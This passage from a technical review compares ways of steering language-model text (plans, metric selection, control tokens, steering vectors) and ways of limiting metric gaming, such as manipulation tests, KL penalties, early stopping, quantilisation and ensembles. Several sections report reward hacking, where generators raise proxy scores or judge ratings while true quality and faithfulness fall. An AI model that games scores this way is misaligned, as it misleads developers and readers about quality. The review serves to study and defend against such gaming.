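| EhiMeNLP | Selection, six models | 0.000 | 0.902 | 0.845 |
| UoL-UPF | Selection, several models | 0.000 | 0.856 | 0.857 |
| Archaeology | Level feedback and selection, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.265 | 0.782 | 0.789 |
| taskGen | Selection, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.628 | 0.856 | 0.826 |
| taskGen | Prompt only, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.592 | 0.791 | 0.786 |
| HULAT-UC3M | Prompt only, Llama 3 8B | 0.608 | 0.793 | 0.806 |
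| ITU | Three fixed steps, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.797 | 0.797 |
| SQUREL | Trained on level and similarity, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.718 | 0.821 | 0.797 |

The entries that used Llama 3.1 8B allow a rough comparison. taskGen selected candidates by level and by meaning, which raised both similarity scores but barely changed the level error. Archaeology told the model the measured level of each attempt and let it try up to five times. Its level error was less than half that of taskGen's prompt, and its similarity scores were about the same. ITU's entry is the closest to steering through a plan, because the team decided beforehand that the model would simplify the sentences, then simplify the words, and then add explanations. It scored about the same as the plain prompts, although it used a stronger model.

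The perfect level scores look less impressive next to the teachers' results. When the organisers ran their classifier on the teachers' simplifications, the level error averaged 0.6. By this measure, the prompted systems did as well as experienced teachers. The two teams with an error of zero had used the organisers' classifier to discard candidates at the wrong level, which is a clear case of metric interference. Their outputs scored better on the classifier than the teachers' texts, but nobody asked learners or teachers whether those outputs suited the level better.

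The winning entry, described in *EhiMeNLP at TSAR 2025 Shared Task* (Miyata, Horiguchi and colleagues, 2025), generated up to 120 candidates per text, kept those whose level was closest to the target, and chose the one most similar to the source. More than half of the chosen texts (103 of 200) came from a prompt that named no target level and only asked repeatedly for a slightly simpler version, so the selection rule steered them to the target. When all the candidates came from GPT-5 with a single type of prompt, the level error was between 0.20 and 0.39. According to Alva-Manchego and colleagues, the team's GPT-5 entries also selected among candidates, so the winning entry's improvement to zero error came from more varied candidates.

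Similarity to the source is a poor test of faithfulness in this task, because a system can score well by changing very little. Another SQUREL entry, which mostly replaced individual hard words, had the highest source similarity, 0.979, and a level error of 1.153.

A text with a high score can also contain invented content. *HULAT-UC3M at TSAR 2025 Shared Task* (Sanchez-Gomez, Moreno and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 8B with Ettin, a 400-million-parameter model, on the practice texts. With the shorter of two prompts, Ettin scored 0.82 for similarity to the source and Llama scored 0.72. But when the researchers read the outputs, they found that Ettin's were often repetitive or contained invented details. In a text about *Life of Pi*, Ettin added that the boy was a vegetarian who had to feed the tiger. Llama scored higher on AlignScore, a metric of factual consistency that the competition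 did not use, by 0.60 to 0.56, and the team entered Llama in the competition.

How reliably a prompt works also depends on the size of the change requested. Huynh and Cao (2025) found in *OUNLP at TSAR 2025 Shared Task* that performance was closely related to the gap between the source level and the target level. A developer who tests a method only on small changes will therefore overestimate its consistency.

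### Selecting for similarity to a hidden reference

The teachers' versions counted for a third of the final score, but the teams couldn't see them. Hayakawa, Khallaf and colleagues (2025), in *UoL-UPF at TSAR 2025 Shared Task*, set out to match them anyway:

1. Four models answered four prompts five times each, giving 80 candidates per text. The team's best entry added up to 80 more, assembled from sentences that other models had simplified one by one.
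2. A filter kept the candidates closest to the target level, according to the official classifier.
3. The program ranked these by similarity to the source and kept up to 20 that differed enough in wording.
4. MBR decoding, with MeaningBERT as the metric, made the final choice.

If the pool of candidates is good, the typical candidate that MBR selects has a fair chance of resembling what a teacher would write. With this approach, the team's two main entries came first and second on similarity to the reference. The team also tried other ways of choosing among the candidates at the right level. These are the results for A2.

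| Choice | Similarity to source | Similarity to reference |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.756 | 0.779 |
| Most similar to the source | 0.896 | 0.814 |
| Full method | 0.836 | 0.840 |

This explains the difference between the two leading teams. EhiMeNLP selected for similarity to the source and scored higher than UoL-UPF on that measure. UoL-UPF selected for typicality and scored higher on the other measure.

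To examine where the metric went wrong, Hayakawa and colleagues published a linguist's comments on the selected output and 19 other candidates for one text, about a crime novelist from Glasgow. The selected output was a good simplification. But the candidate with the highest reference similarity, 0.874, contained details that the linguist marked as inaccurate. The candidate judged best for learners scored only 0.768, and even it described the novelist's neighbourhood as poor, when the source mentions only its crime rate. One text is not enough to tell how often this happens, though the researchers' wider reading also found limited agreement between the scores and human judgement.

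### Control tokens

Selection needs many attempts for each text. Hubarava and Gao (2026), in *Taming CATS*, trained models to meet a target in one attempt. They scored each human-written simplification in their training data with a readability formula and put the score in front of it as a short tag, called a control token. The model learns what text with a given tag looks like, so a developer who wants a summary at grade 6 supplies the tag for grade 6.

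The method is metric-aware because it uses the formula to label every training example. But it doesn't use scores to select outputs or to reward the model for hitting the target, so the model learns only to imitate human simplifications at each level. The model therefore has less opportunity to exploit the formula than it would under reinforcement learning.

Hubarava and Gao trained models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on texts from medicine, public administration, news and Wikipedia. With Flesch-Kincaid tags, Qwen3-8B missed the target by an average of 1.0 school grades for public-administration sentences and 2.3 for medical ones. The dataset mattered more than model size. The models controlled length less well than readability. In most of the sentence-level data, the simple version is about as long as the original, so the models had few examples of shortening to train on.

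The effect on quality is hard to judge because the metrics disagree. For Llama 3.1 8B on the public-administration sentences, training cut the average miss from 6.5 grades to 2.2. The LENS score fell from 69 to 55, but SARI, which rewards a system for adding, deleting and keeping the same words as human simplifiers, rose from 23 to 42. Hubarava and Gao collected no human ratings that could settle the disagreement.

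One of their examples shows how a model can reach a readability target by being less faithful to the source. In the source sentence, something can destroy an entire orchard in a single season "under optimal conditions". Qwen3-8B and two Llama models left out the condition. Omitting it shortens the sentence and lowers its reading grade, but turns a qualified claim into a general one. Mistral-7B copied the sentence unchanged, which is faithful but does not follow the request.

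### Steering vectors in summarisation

A steering vector changes a model's activations, the numbers each layer passes on. To make a vector for optimism, a researcher runs the model on pairs of texts, one optimistic and one pessimistic, and records one layer's activations for each. The vector is the average difference between the two sets. While the model writes, a program multiplies the vector by a strength λ and adds it to the same layer's activations.

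The vector describes no content and scores nothing, so it is neither a plan nor a metric. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) builds vectors from 100 pairs of texts for each quality and uses them to steer 13 models of up to 70 billion parameters as they summarise chats, news articles and scientific papers.

The vectors worked for topic, sentiment and readability. The table compares them with prompts for one of the smallest models, Llama 1B, on news articles. Sentiment scores range from −1 to 1.

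| Method | Average sentiment |
|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | −0.08 |
| Prompt asking for an optimistic summary | 0.27 |
| Vector, λ = 1 | 0.20 |
| Vector, λ = 2 | 0.79 |

Steering at strengths above about 2 substantially reduced text quality in every model. At first, the model invented facts that fit the requested attribute. With stronger steering, it repeated words associated with that attribute until the text became incoherent. Invented facts were much more common when the researchers steered sentiment than when they steered readability, probably because making a summary of bad news more positive requires some good news to include. Larger models tolerated stronger steering.

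Prompts had almost no effect on the quality scores, but they gave weaker control than steering vectors in small models. In larger models, the two methods were about equally effective. Combining them made it possible to use a weaker vector. With Gemma 12B, a prompt plus a vector at strength 0.5 shifted sentiment about as far as a vector at strength 1.5 without the prompt. Braun and colleagues found the invented facts by reading summaries, while their quality scores measured fluency, repetition and similarity to reference summaries. They do not report how often factual errors occurred at each strength.

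More recent evidence also favours prompts. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, measuring how clearly the answers expressed a requested concept and how fluency, knowledge, reasoning and safety changed. No activation-steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a good prompt without causing more side effects. When the researchers switched the prompts from English to four other languages, the steering vectors often kept their effect on the requested concept, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant.

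A metric enters when someone uses scores to choose λ, as it does when a developer picks among plans by score. Yang and colleagues chose one strength per method for part of their study by maximising

O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

where a language-model judge rates concept expression (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F) from 0 to 2. O is 0 if any of the three is 0. A relevant, fluent answer that hardly expresses the concept (C = 1, I = 2, F = 2) scores 1.5, and stronger expression can raise it to 2. This works for open questions. For summaries, the formula would detect the repetition but could miss the invented facts, because a summary can be fluent, relevant, optimistic and false. A developer who tuned λ this way might settle on a strength at which the model has started to make things up.

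### When faithfulness is the target

If steering damages faithfulness, a developer might steer by a faithfulness metric. Work on a different kind of faithfulness suggests that the choice of metric would matter a lot. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, Sun (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model answers that the blood-pressure trial doesn't show fewer strokes, and explains that the trial was too short. The explanation agrees with the trial report, but it is unfaithful in Sun's sense if the model would have given the same answer about a trial of any length.

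One of the papers in the thesis, *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tests what happens when this kind of faithfulness becomes a training target. The researchers had three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters write out their reasoning on multiple-choice questions, sampled several chains of reasoning per question, and scored them with one faithfulness metric. They then trained the models either to prefer the highest-scoring chain to the lowest or just to imitate the highest, and checked the other metrics.

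Four of the metrics record how far the probability of the original answer falls when the researchers cut the written reasoning short, replace it with dots, insert a mistake or paraphrase it. If the probability drops from 0.80 to 0.55 after an inserted mistake, the score is 0.25, which suggests that the answer depended on the reasoning. Paraphrasing should leave the probability unchanged. A fifth metric compares the input words that influenced the reasoning with those that influenced the answer. The sixth makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind each step and records how often the answer changes.

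Training on one of the four alteration metrics improved the other three in only 96 of 144 tests. Random changes would have produced improvements in about half. Training on inserted mistakes made the paraphrase score worse in 8 of 12 tests. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model trained to react to changes in its reasoning also reacts to changes that don't affect the meaning. Training on the unlearning metric improved the other metrics more often, in 47 of 55 tests, but the gains were small. On science questions, training directly on the unlearning metric raised the score on that metric by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

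Nobody knows how a model reached its answer, so there is no true score to compare these metrics with, and Sun and colleagues don't claim that any of them is valid. Faithfulness to a source is easier to check, because a person can read the trial report. Faithfulness metrics can still disagree, as SummaC and FActScore did in the planning experiments of Du and colleagues. A developer who uses one of them to select summaries should expect that some of the gain won't appear on the other.

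### What a direct comparison would need

To compare a plan with a metric on trial summaries, a researcher would need:

- one generator and four conditions: a plain prompt, a plan, selection by a metric, and both together
- a plan fixed before anyone sees a score
- a random pick from the same candidates, to separate the effect of the metric from that of sampling
- equal limits on length, and a record of the computation each condition uses
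- several complete runs on some of the reports, to measure consistency
- raters who see all the conditions without knowing which is which, and a separate check of every claim against the trial report

The study would need about 200 reports to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, d = 0.2, at the usual 5% significance level. Here d is the average difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation of the differences across reports. For other values of d, the number of reports needed is about 7.8/d².

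Until someone runs such a study, the routes can be compared only across different tasks and models. In the table below, "untested" means none of the studies discussed measured the property directly. The table has no column for variation between repeated runs on the same input because hardly any of these studies report it.

| Route | Consistency: reaching the target | Faithfulness to the request: avoiding other changes | Faithfulness to the source |
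|---|---|---|---|
| Plan made without the metric | Short texts mostly follow the plan; book chapters drift from it | Largely untested; summaries grew 44% longer in one study | No reliable gain unless someone also checks the plan's facts |
| Instructions in the prompt | Often miss, especially when the request is large | Frequent side effects | Largely untested; automatic quality scores barely change |
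| Selection by score | Improves with more candidates, at least on the metric used | Slightly fewer side effects | Mixed: human raters found fewer errors with some metrics and more with others |
| Training on scores | Closest to the target in the steerability study | About as many side effects as before training | Mixed: fewer translation errors in most languages, more wrong names in one |
| Control tokens | Within one to three school grades for the better models | Untested | Untested, though one example lost a condition |
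| Steering vectors | Strong control, which breaks down at high strength | Few side effects on style at moderate strength | Invented facts at high strength |

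## Ways to limit the damage

A metric that correlates well with human ratings can still be unsafe to optimise, so developers need other safeguards. They can look for a metric that is harder to inflate, steer less strongly, combine several metrics, or change how they produce and check the texts.

### Testing whether a metric can be gamed

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, distinguish two properties. A metric has statistical alignment if its scores agree with human ratings. It has strategic alignment if a writer can't raise the score without adding relevant information. They put metrics that compare a text with a reference through three tests:

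1. They calculate the rank correlation between the scores and human ratings of ordinary texts.
2. They degrade each text, for example by deleting every other sentence, and check that the average score falls.
3. They manipulate each text without adding facts, for example by rephrasing it, padding it with filler or exaggerating its claims, and check that the average score does not rise.

For the blood-pressure trial, deleting the dizziness figures would be a degradation, and changing "lowered blood pressure a little" to "achieved a breakthrough in blood pressure" would be a manipulation.

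Language models acting as judges agreed best with people. On news summaries, the four judges' scores had correlations of 0.40 to 0.48 with human ratings, compared with 0.11 for ROUGE-L. But manipulation significantly raised their scores in 18 to 26 of 30 tests. On answers to general questions, all four judges gave higher scores both when a model hedged every claim and when it exaggerated every claim. GPT-4o-mini's scores rose by 0.79 standard deviations with hedging and 0.62 with exaggeration, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose by 0.30 and 0.18. Hedging and exaggeration change the content in opposite ways and are unlikely to both improve an answer, so the judges were probably responding to the smoother prose that a language model produces when it rewrites a text.

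Some degraded texts also scored higher. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote answers to medical questions from limited context, the scores given by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose by 1.18 standard deviations. A few of the new answers may have been better, since a capable model knows a lot of medicine. But scores from the same judge also rose by 0.28 for news summaries rewritten from little more than the headline and opening paragraph.

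The evidence about manipulated summaries is thinner. Xu and colleagues tried only rephrasing and filler on them, and GPT-5-mini resisted both.

### Scoring by shared information

As an alternative, Xu and colleagues score a text by the information it shares with a reference that someone else wrote from the same source. If X is the summary and Y the reference, their mutual information is

I(X; Y) = E[ln( p(x, y) / (p(x)·p(y)) )]

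The ratio compares how often the two texts occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. If reading the summary doesn't help predict the reference, the mutual information is zero. A sentence that suits any trial, such as "More research is needed", adds almost nothing to the mutual information.

The appeal of this measure comes from a theorem called the data-processing inequality. If someone turns the summary X into a new version X′ using only X, then

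I(X′; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Padding or exaggerating a summary therefore can't increase the information it shares with the reference. The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The writers of the summary and the reference must have worked independently from the same source. A reference from the same generator could share its habits and mistakes.
- Whoever revises the summary must not consult the reference or the trial report. A generator that rereads the report can raise the score, which is fair if it adds facts.
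- The metric has to estimate mutual information accurately. If its average error is at most ε for every kind of manipulation, manipulation can raise the expected score by up to 2ε. Xu and colleagues call this a strong condition, because estimates may be poor for unusual texts.

The inequality also concerns information, not truth. If a program swapped "tablet" and "placebo" in every summary, readers who knew about the swap could reverse it, so the mutual information would stay the same. A practical metric can still catch the error if it checks whether the claims match.

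The best new metric includes such a check. A language model splits the reference into individual statements, and a judge decides which of them the summary supports. The judge then does the same with references about other subjects. The score is the share of statements in the matching reference that the summary supports, minus the average share for the unrelated references. This score estimates a variant of mutual information that obeys the same inequality.

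Suppose the reference for the blood-pressure trial has five statements, one of which is "More research is needed". A summary that supports three of the other four scores 3/5, or 0.6. Adding "More research is needed" raises the share of this reference's statements that the summary supports to 0.8. But if the unrelated references also have five statements each, including that one, the share of their statements that it supports rises from 0 to 0.2, and the score stays at 0.6 (0.8 − 0.2).

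The table compares this metric with three of the judges and two older information metrics. GEM measures how much the summary raises the probability a language model assigns to the reference. TVD-MI uses a judge's verdict on whether two whole texts describe the same item.

| Metric | Correlation, news summaries | Correlation, medical answers | Manipulations that raised the score (of 30) | Degradations missed (of 37) |
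|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.48 | 0.26 | 19 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.45 | 0.30 | 18 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 20 | 5 |
| GEM | 0.14 | 0.11 | 7 | 5 |
| TVD-MI | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0 | 15 |
| New statement metric | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0 | 3 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 also made the decisions inside the new metric, so the resistance to manipulation comes from the comparison with references and not from a better model. But on news summaries, the metric agreed with people much less than the judges did. TVD-MI's results show that the manipulation test isn't enough by itself, because a metric passes if its score doesn't rise significantly, and one that barely responds to changes in the text can easily pass.

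The new metric would suit the trial summaries only as a check on content. Because it is resistant to rephrasing, its score can't reflect clearer wording, which is the purpose of a plain-language summary. It also counts only which reference statements the summary supports, so adding "The tablet lowers cholesterol" wouldn't reduce the score if no reference statement concerned cholesterol. And a new trial report has no human-written summary to serve as the reference.

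Xu and colleagues tested a fixed list of manipulations and did not steer a generator toward the new metric. Their result of 0 out of 30 therefore shows resistance only to the manipulations on that list. They recommend tests in which an adversary searches for new ways to raise the score.

### Applying less pressure

With any metric, a developer can stop optimising before the metric's errors dominate. Stopping early should help because, according to *Embedded Agency*, the variants of Goodhart's law tend to appear one after another as optimisation increases. The first, regressional Goodhart, slows improvement but doesn't reverse it.

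The standard safeguard in reinforcement learning is a penalty on K, which Gao and colleagues found worked like stopping training early. At any given K, the penalty allowed a higher proxy score but didn't measurably improve the gold score. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

Later results are mixed. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training Llama 3.1 8B to score well with a 14-billion-parameter judge, using four penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1. Reward hacking, as measured by a larger model used as the gold standard, was similar at every weight. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), however, a KL penalty worked fairly well. A penalty on the size of the training gradient usually worked better, especially when the reward model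 was weak. With the strongest reward model, periodically resetting the reference model for the KL penalty worked slightly better still.

A KL penalty doesn't correct the metric's errors, so it penalises changes whether they are harmful or useful. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge" for this reason and recommends correcting the reward itself.

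The right limit on K also depends on how many comparisons the metric was trained on. The scaling law of Aouad and colleagues implies a budget that grows like ln(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. With 3,000 comparisons and p = 1%, this is ln 30, or 3.4, about the optimisation pressure of best-of-80. A hundred times as much data would raise it only to 8.0. A developer can't calculate an exact limit from the formula, because it omits constants and she won't know p.

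A small reported K can also be misleading. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose training reward favoured answers that looked lawyerly. Between steps 15 and 45, accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%, while the reported K rose from 0.001 to only 0.00725. If that K applied to whole answers, it could change the frequency of any outcome by at most √(K/2), or about 6 percentage points, so a 17-point fall would be unlikely. The figure is probably an average per token. Over a 300-token answer, it would add up to about 2.2, more than the K of best-of-16. Anyone setting a limit on K needs to know whether the training software reports it per token or per answer.

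A developer can watch an outside evaluation and stop training when it worsens, instead of fixing K in advance. *EvalStop* (2026) tested this for platforms that run many training jobs. Stopping every job at a fixed point ended 64.5% of the healthy ones. Waiting for the training loss to level off caught 38.3% of the jobs that were exploiting their reward and stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones. With the outside evaluation, 98.3% of the stops were correct and 1.5% of healthy jobs ended early. The method needs an evaluation that the generator hasn't learned to exploit.

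In best-of-N, the developer can limit the damage by drawing fewer samples or by favouring the top-scoring one less strongly. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment in which quality declined beyond 16 samples when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, roughly the rate at which annotators disagree. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces HedgeTune, which looks for the strength of selection at which true quality peaks. The paper's hedged methods significantly outperformed ordinary best-of-N with little extra computation. A developer applying this to trial summaries would need some trustworthy ratings to locate the peak.

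Softer selection is only a partial remedy. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on robot-control models with 75 candidate actions to choose from. No setting was best for both safety and task completion under every type of scoring error, and the overall benefit was modest.

Reducing optimisation pressure also gives up some real improvement. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers say they don't expect a general limit on optimisation to be cost-effective, because it would restrict useful planning as well as harmful planning. They are writing about capable AI agents, for which this loss may matter more than it does for a summariser.

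### Choosing at random from the best

Quantilisation limits optimisation by choosing at random from the top fraction of the options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety. The method needs a base distribution, which for the trial summaries could be the generator's ordinary drafts. Choosing from the top fraction q makes no draft more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that choosing from the top 10% can therefore do at most ten times as much harm, on average, as drawing from the base distribution.

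The earlier example of the false claim about strokes shows the effect. One draft in a hundred makes the claim, and the scorer rates that draft far above the others although its true quality is −2. The table assumes that the random choices are made from a very large pool of drafts.

| Selection | Chance of the false claim | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 10% | 0.79 |
| Best of 64 | 47% | −0.08 |
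| Random from the top 20% | 5% | 0.86 |
| Random from the top 10% | 10% | 0.95 |
| Random from the top 5% | 20% | 0.82 |
| Random from the top 1% | 100% | −2.00 |

Best-of-10 and a random choice from the top 10% carry about the same risk, but the random choice gives better summaries. Taylor proved that quantilisation is optimal among strategies with the same limit on expected harm. Quantilisation needs more drafts than best-of-10. With only 20, choosing at random between the best two also carries a 10% risk and gives an average quality of 0.86.

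The last row shows how much the result depends on the fraction. If the developer chooses from the top 1% of drafts, every draft she gets will contain false claims. To avoid this, she would have to know roughly how common such drafts are.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a more general guarantee. Let k be the most by which the metric overrates the base distribution on average, and c the most by which it can underrate any single output. Then

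average true quality ≥ average score − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

Suppose the metric overrates ordinary drafts by one point on average and never underrates a draft. If the top 10% have an average score of 90, their true quality averages at least 80. If the top 1% average 96, the guaranteed average is only −4. If the metric can underrate some drafts by up to 5 points, the guarantee for the top 10% falls from 80 to 35, because underrated drafts lower the average error and can hide serious overrating among the top drafts. With no limit on underrating, quantilisation has no guarantee, and plain imitation of the base distribution is safer.

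Carey tested quantilisers on two control tasks and a pinball game, using human play as the base distribution. They beat agents that maximised the proxy in all three, but only one, which used the top 1% in the hopping-robot task, did much better than simple imitation. In the other two tasks, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. These tests don't show how well the method would work for text.

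A forum post, *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, proposes measuring a limit on the proxy's error and using it to set the fraction. For the trial summaries, the developer could have people rate a sample of ordinary drafts, estimate how far the metric overrates them, and choose from a smaller fraction only if the error is small. The post supports this with theory and toy examples but doesn't test it on language models.

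The method also needs a safe base distribution. *Embedded Agency* compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, but asks where trusted distributions come from. If most ordinary drafts omit the dizziness, so may most of the top 10%. MIRI also acknowledges that repeated choices weaken the method. If a program builds a summary through ten successive choices, each from the top 10%, a bad summary can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution, compared with up to 10 times for a single choice.

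### Combining several metrics

The simplest ensemble averages the scores of several metrics. A more cautious one subtracts the standard deviation from the average, which penalises texts on which the metrics disagree. Suppose three metrics give one summary scores of 80, 78 and 82. A second summary, which falsely claims that the tablet prevents strokes, gets 95, 90 and 60. The second has the higher average, 81.7 against 80, but after the subtraction the first scores higher, 78.4 against 66.2. If all three metrics had given the second summary similarly high scores, it would still have ranked first.

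Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how often such agreement on errors occurs. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then turned each language model into five reward models. The 25 reward models at each size were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time.

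These differences made the ensembles useful. On Reddit posts, summaries selected with a single reward model beat the unsteered generator's summaries 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of five reward models from the same pretraining run reached 87.3%, and an ensemble from five different runs reached 90.0%. These win rates come from a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so they may be too high.

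The ensembles still shared some errors, which reinforcement learning then exploited:

- In conversations, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, from about 8% in the human preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original posts.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

The last result suggests that a model steered by five fact-checkers might learn to leave "12 in 100 people felt dizzy" out of a medical summary, because a missing number can't be marked wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training can move the outputs so far from the original data that all the reward models make the same mistake.

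Newer work hasn't removed this limit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to solve school maths problems from the scores of several evaluator models. The ensemble's scores were steadier than a single evaluator's, but late in training they kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews ensembles that need less computation because they share most of one network or average the weights of several reward models, but these can still have shared errors.

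A few scorers that make different kinds of mistakes give more protection than five scorers of the same kind. The multi-metric selection that worked well in translation combined learned metrics with word-overlap metrics. For the trial summaries, a reasonable set would be a readability judge, a checklist of figures and a question-answering test.

### Penalising unfamiliar texts

A scorer is most likely to fail on texts unlike those it learned from, so a developer can lower the scores of such texts. This approach is called pessimism. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply it to best-of-N. They train a small network on the generator's typical answers to predict the reward model's internal activations. The prediction is accurate for familiar answers and worse for unusual ones, so the error serves as a warning. The adjusted score is

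adjusted score = reward − λ × (prediction error)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The program keeps the answer with the highest adjusted score.

They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and trained the small network only on school maths problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

| Selection by | School maths | Harder maths | Mixed reasoning tasks |
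|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline at large N. But on the two kinds of task the small network hadn't seen, picking the most typical answer worked better than also using the reward model. Much of the benefit therefore came from avoiding strange answers, as MBR decoding does, and the reward model helped little on those tasks.

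Yu and colleagues criticise methods that keep the whole output distribution close to the original, because these also hold back better answers that are unusual. Their own penalty carries a similar risk when the task is writing. If most drafts omit the dizziness, a draft that includes it is unusual and may lose points. A maths test can't measure how often this would happen, because any correct answer gets full marks, however ordinary.

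### Separate evaluation and human ratings

None of these remedies removes metric interference, so the evaluating metric still has to be unrelated to the steering one. Eisenstein and colleagues used two evaluators to judge the models they had trained by reinforcement learning. One had learned from the same human preferences as the steering metric. The other, a prompted PaLM 2 model that had not learned from those preferences, detected more reward hacking, with win rates falling as K grew. Separate evaluation is a tested way to find damage, but it doesn't prevent it.

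A metric with a different name or developer can still be related to the one used for steering. In the translation experiments, most of the other learned metrics failed to detect the harm done by steering with MetricX-QE. It is safer to check the system with another kind of evidence, such as whether readers can answer questions about the dizziness. The developer also has to limit how often she uses this check, because if she revises the system after each poor result, she starts steering by the check as well.

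Human ratings are too expensive to collect for every text, so it makes sense to concentrate them where metrics disagree, while still rating some of the other texts. Suppose two metrics disagree on 100 of 1,000 trial summaries. Raters check 60 of those 100 and find 18 unfaithful (30%), then check 40 of the other 900 and find 2 unfaithful (5%). In total, 20% of the checked summaries are unfaithful, but that is too high an estimate for all 1,000 because the developer deliberately over-sampled the summaries on which the metrics disagree. Weighting each group by its size gives an estimate of 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 5%, or 7.5%.

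In this example, the metrics agree on more than half of the unfaithful summaries. Checking only the disagreements would miss these, including any that result from errors the metrics share. The weighting is standard survey practice, but none of the studies discussed tests the scheme as a defence against over-optimised text.

The ratings need checking too. Wahi describes an incident in which corrupted labels led to the removal of correct compliance rules from a prompt.

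### A fixed plan with light selection

A plan and a metric can also work together, with the plan settling the content and the metric choosing among a few versions of the wording. For the blood-pressure trial, the procedure could be:

1. The developer writes a plan before seeing any scores. Someone else checks it against the trial report and looks for missing facts, such as the dizziness.
2. The generator writes four drafts from the plan.
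3. A separate check rejects any draft that omits a planned fact or makes a claim the report doesn't support.
4. The metric chooses among the remaining drafts. If their scores are close, the program picks one at random.
5. An unrelated metric and human raters evaluate a sample of the finished summaries.

Generating fewer drafts limits the harm from errors that pass the third step. In the example of the false claim about strokes, best-of-4 returns the claim 3.9% of the time, compared with 47% for best-of-64. If the check catches four out of five drafts containing the claim and the generator replaces the rejected ones, the risks fall to 0.8% and 12%.

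Researchers have tested parts of this procedure. Narayan and colleagues removed unsupported details from plans, and Adams and colleagues ranked summaries written from different plans. None of the studies discussed combines light selection with a plan made without the metric and then has people compare the result with each method alone.

Combining the two methods may also gain less than the sum of their separate gains. Drafts written from one plan are likely to be similar, so selecting among them by the metric helps less. In the simple model where quality and error vary equally, best-of-4 raises true quality by about 0.73 standard deviations. If the plan halves the variation in quality between drafts but not the scorer's errors, the gain falls to about 0.23.
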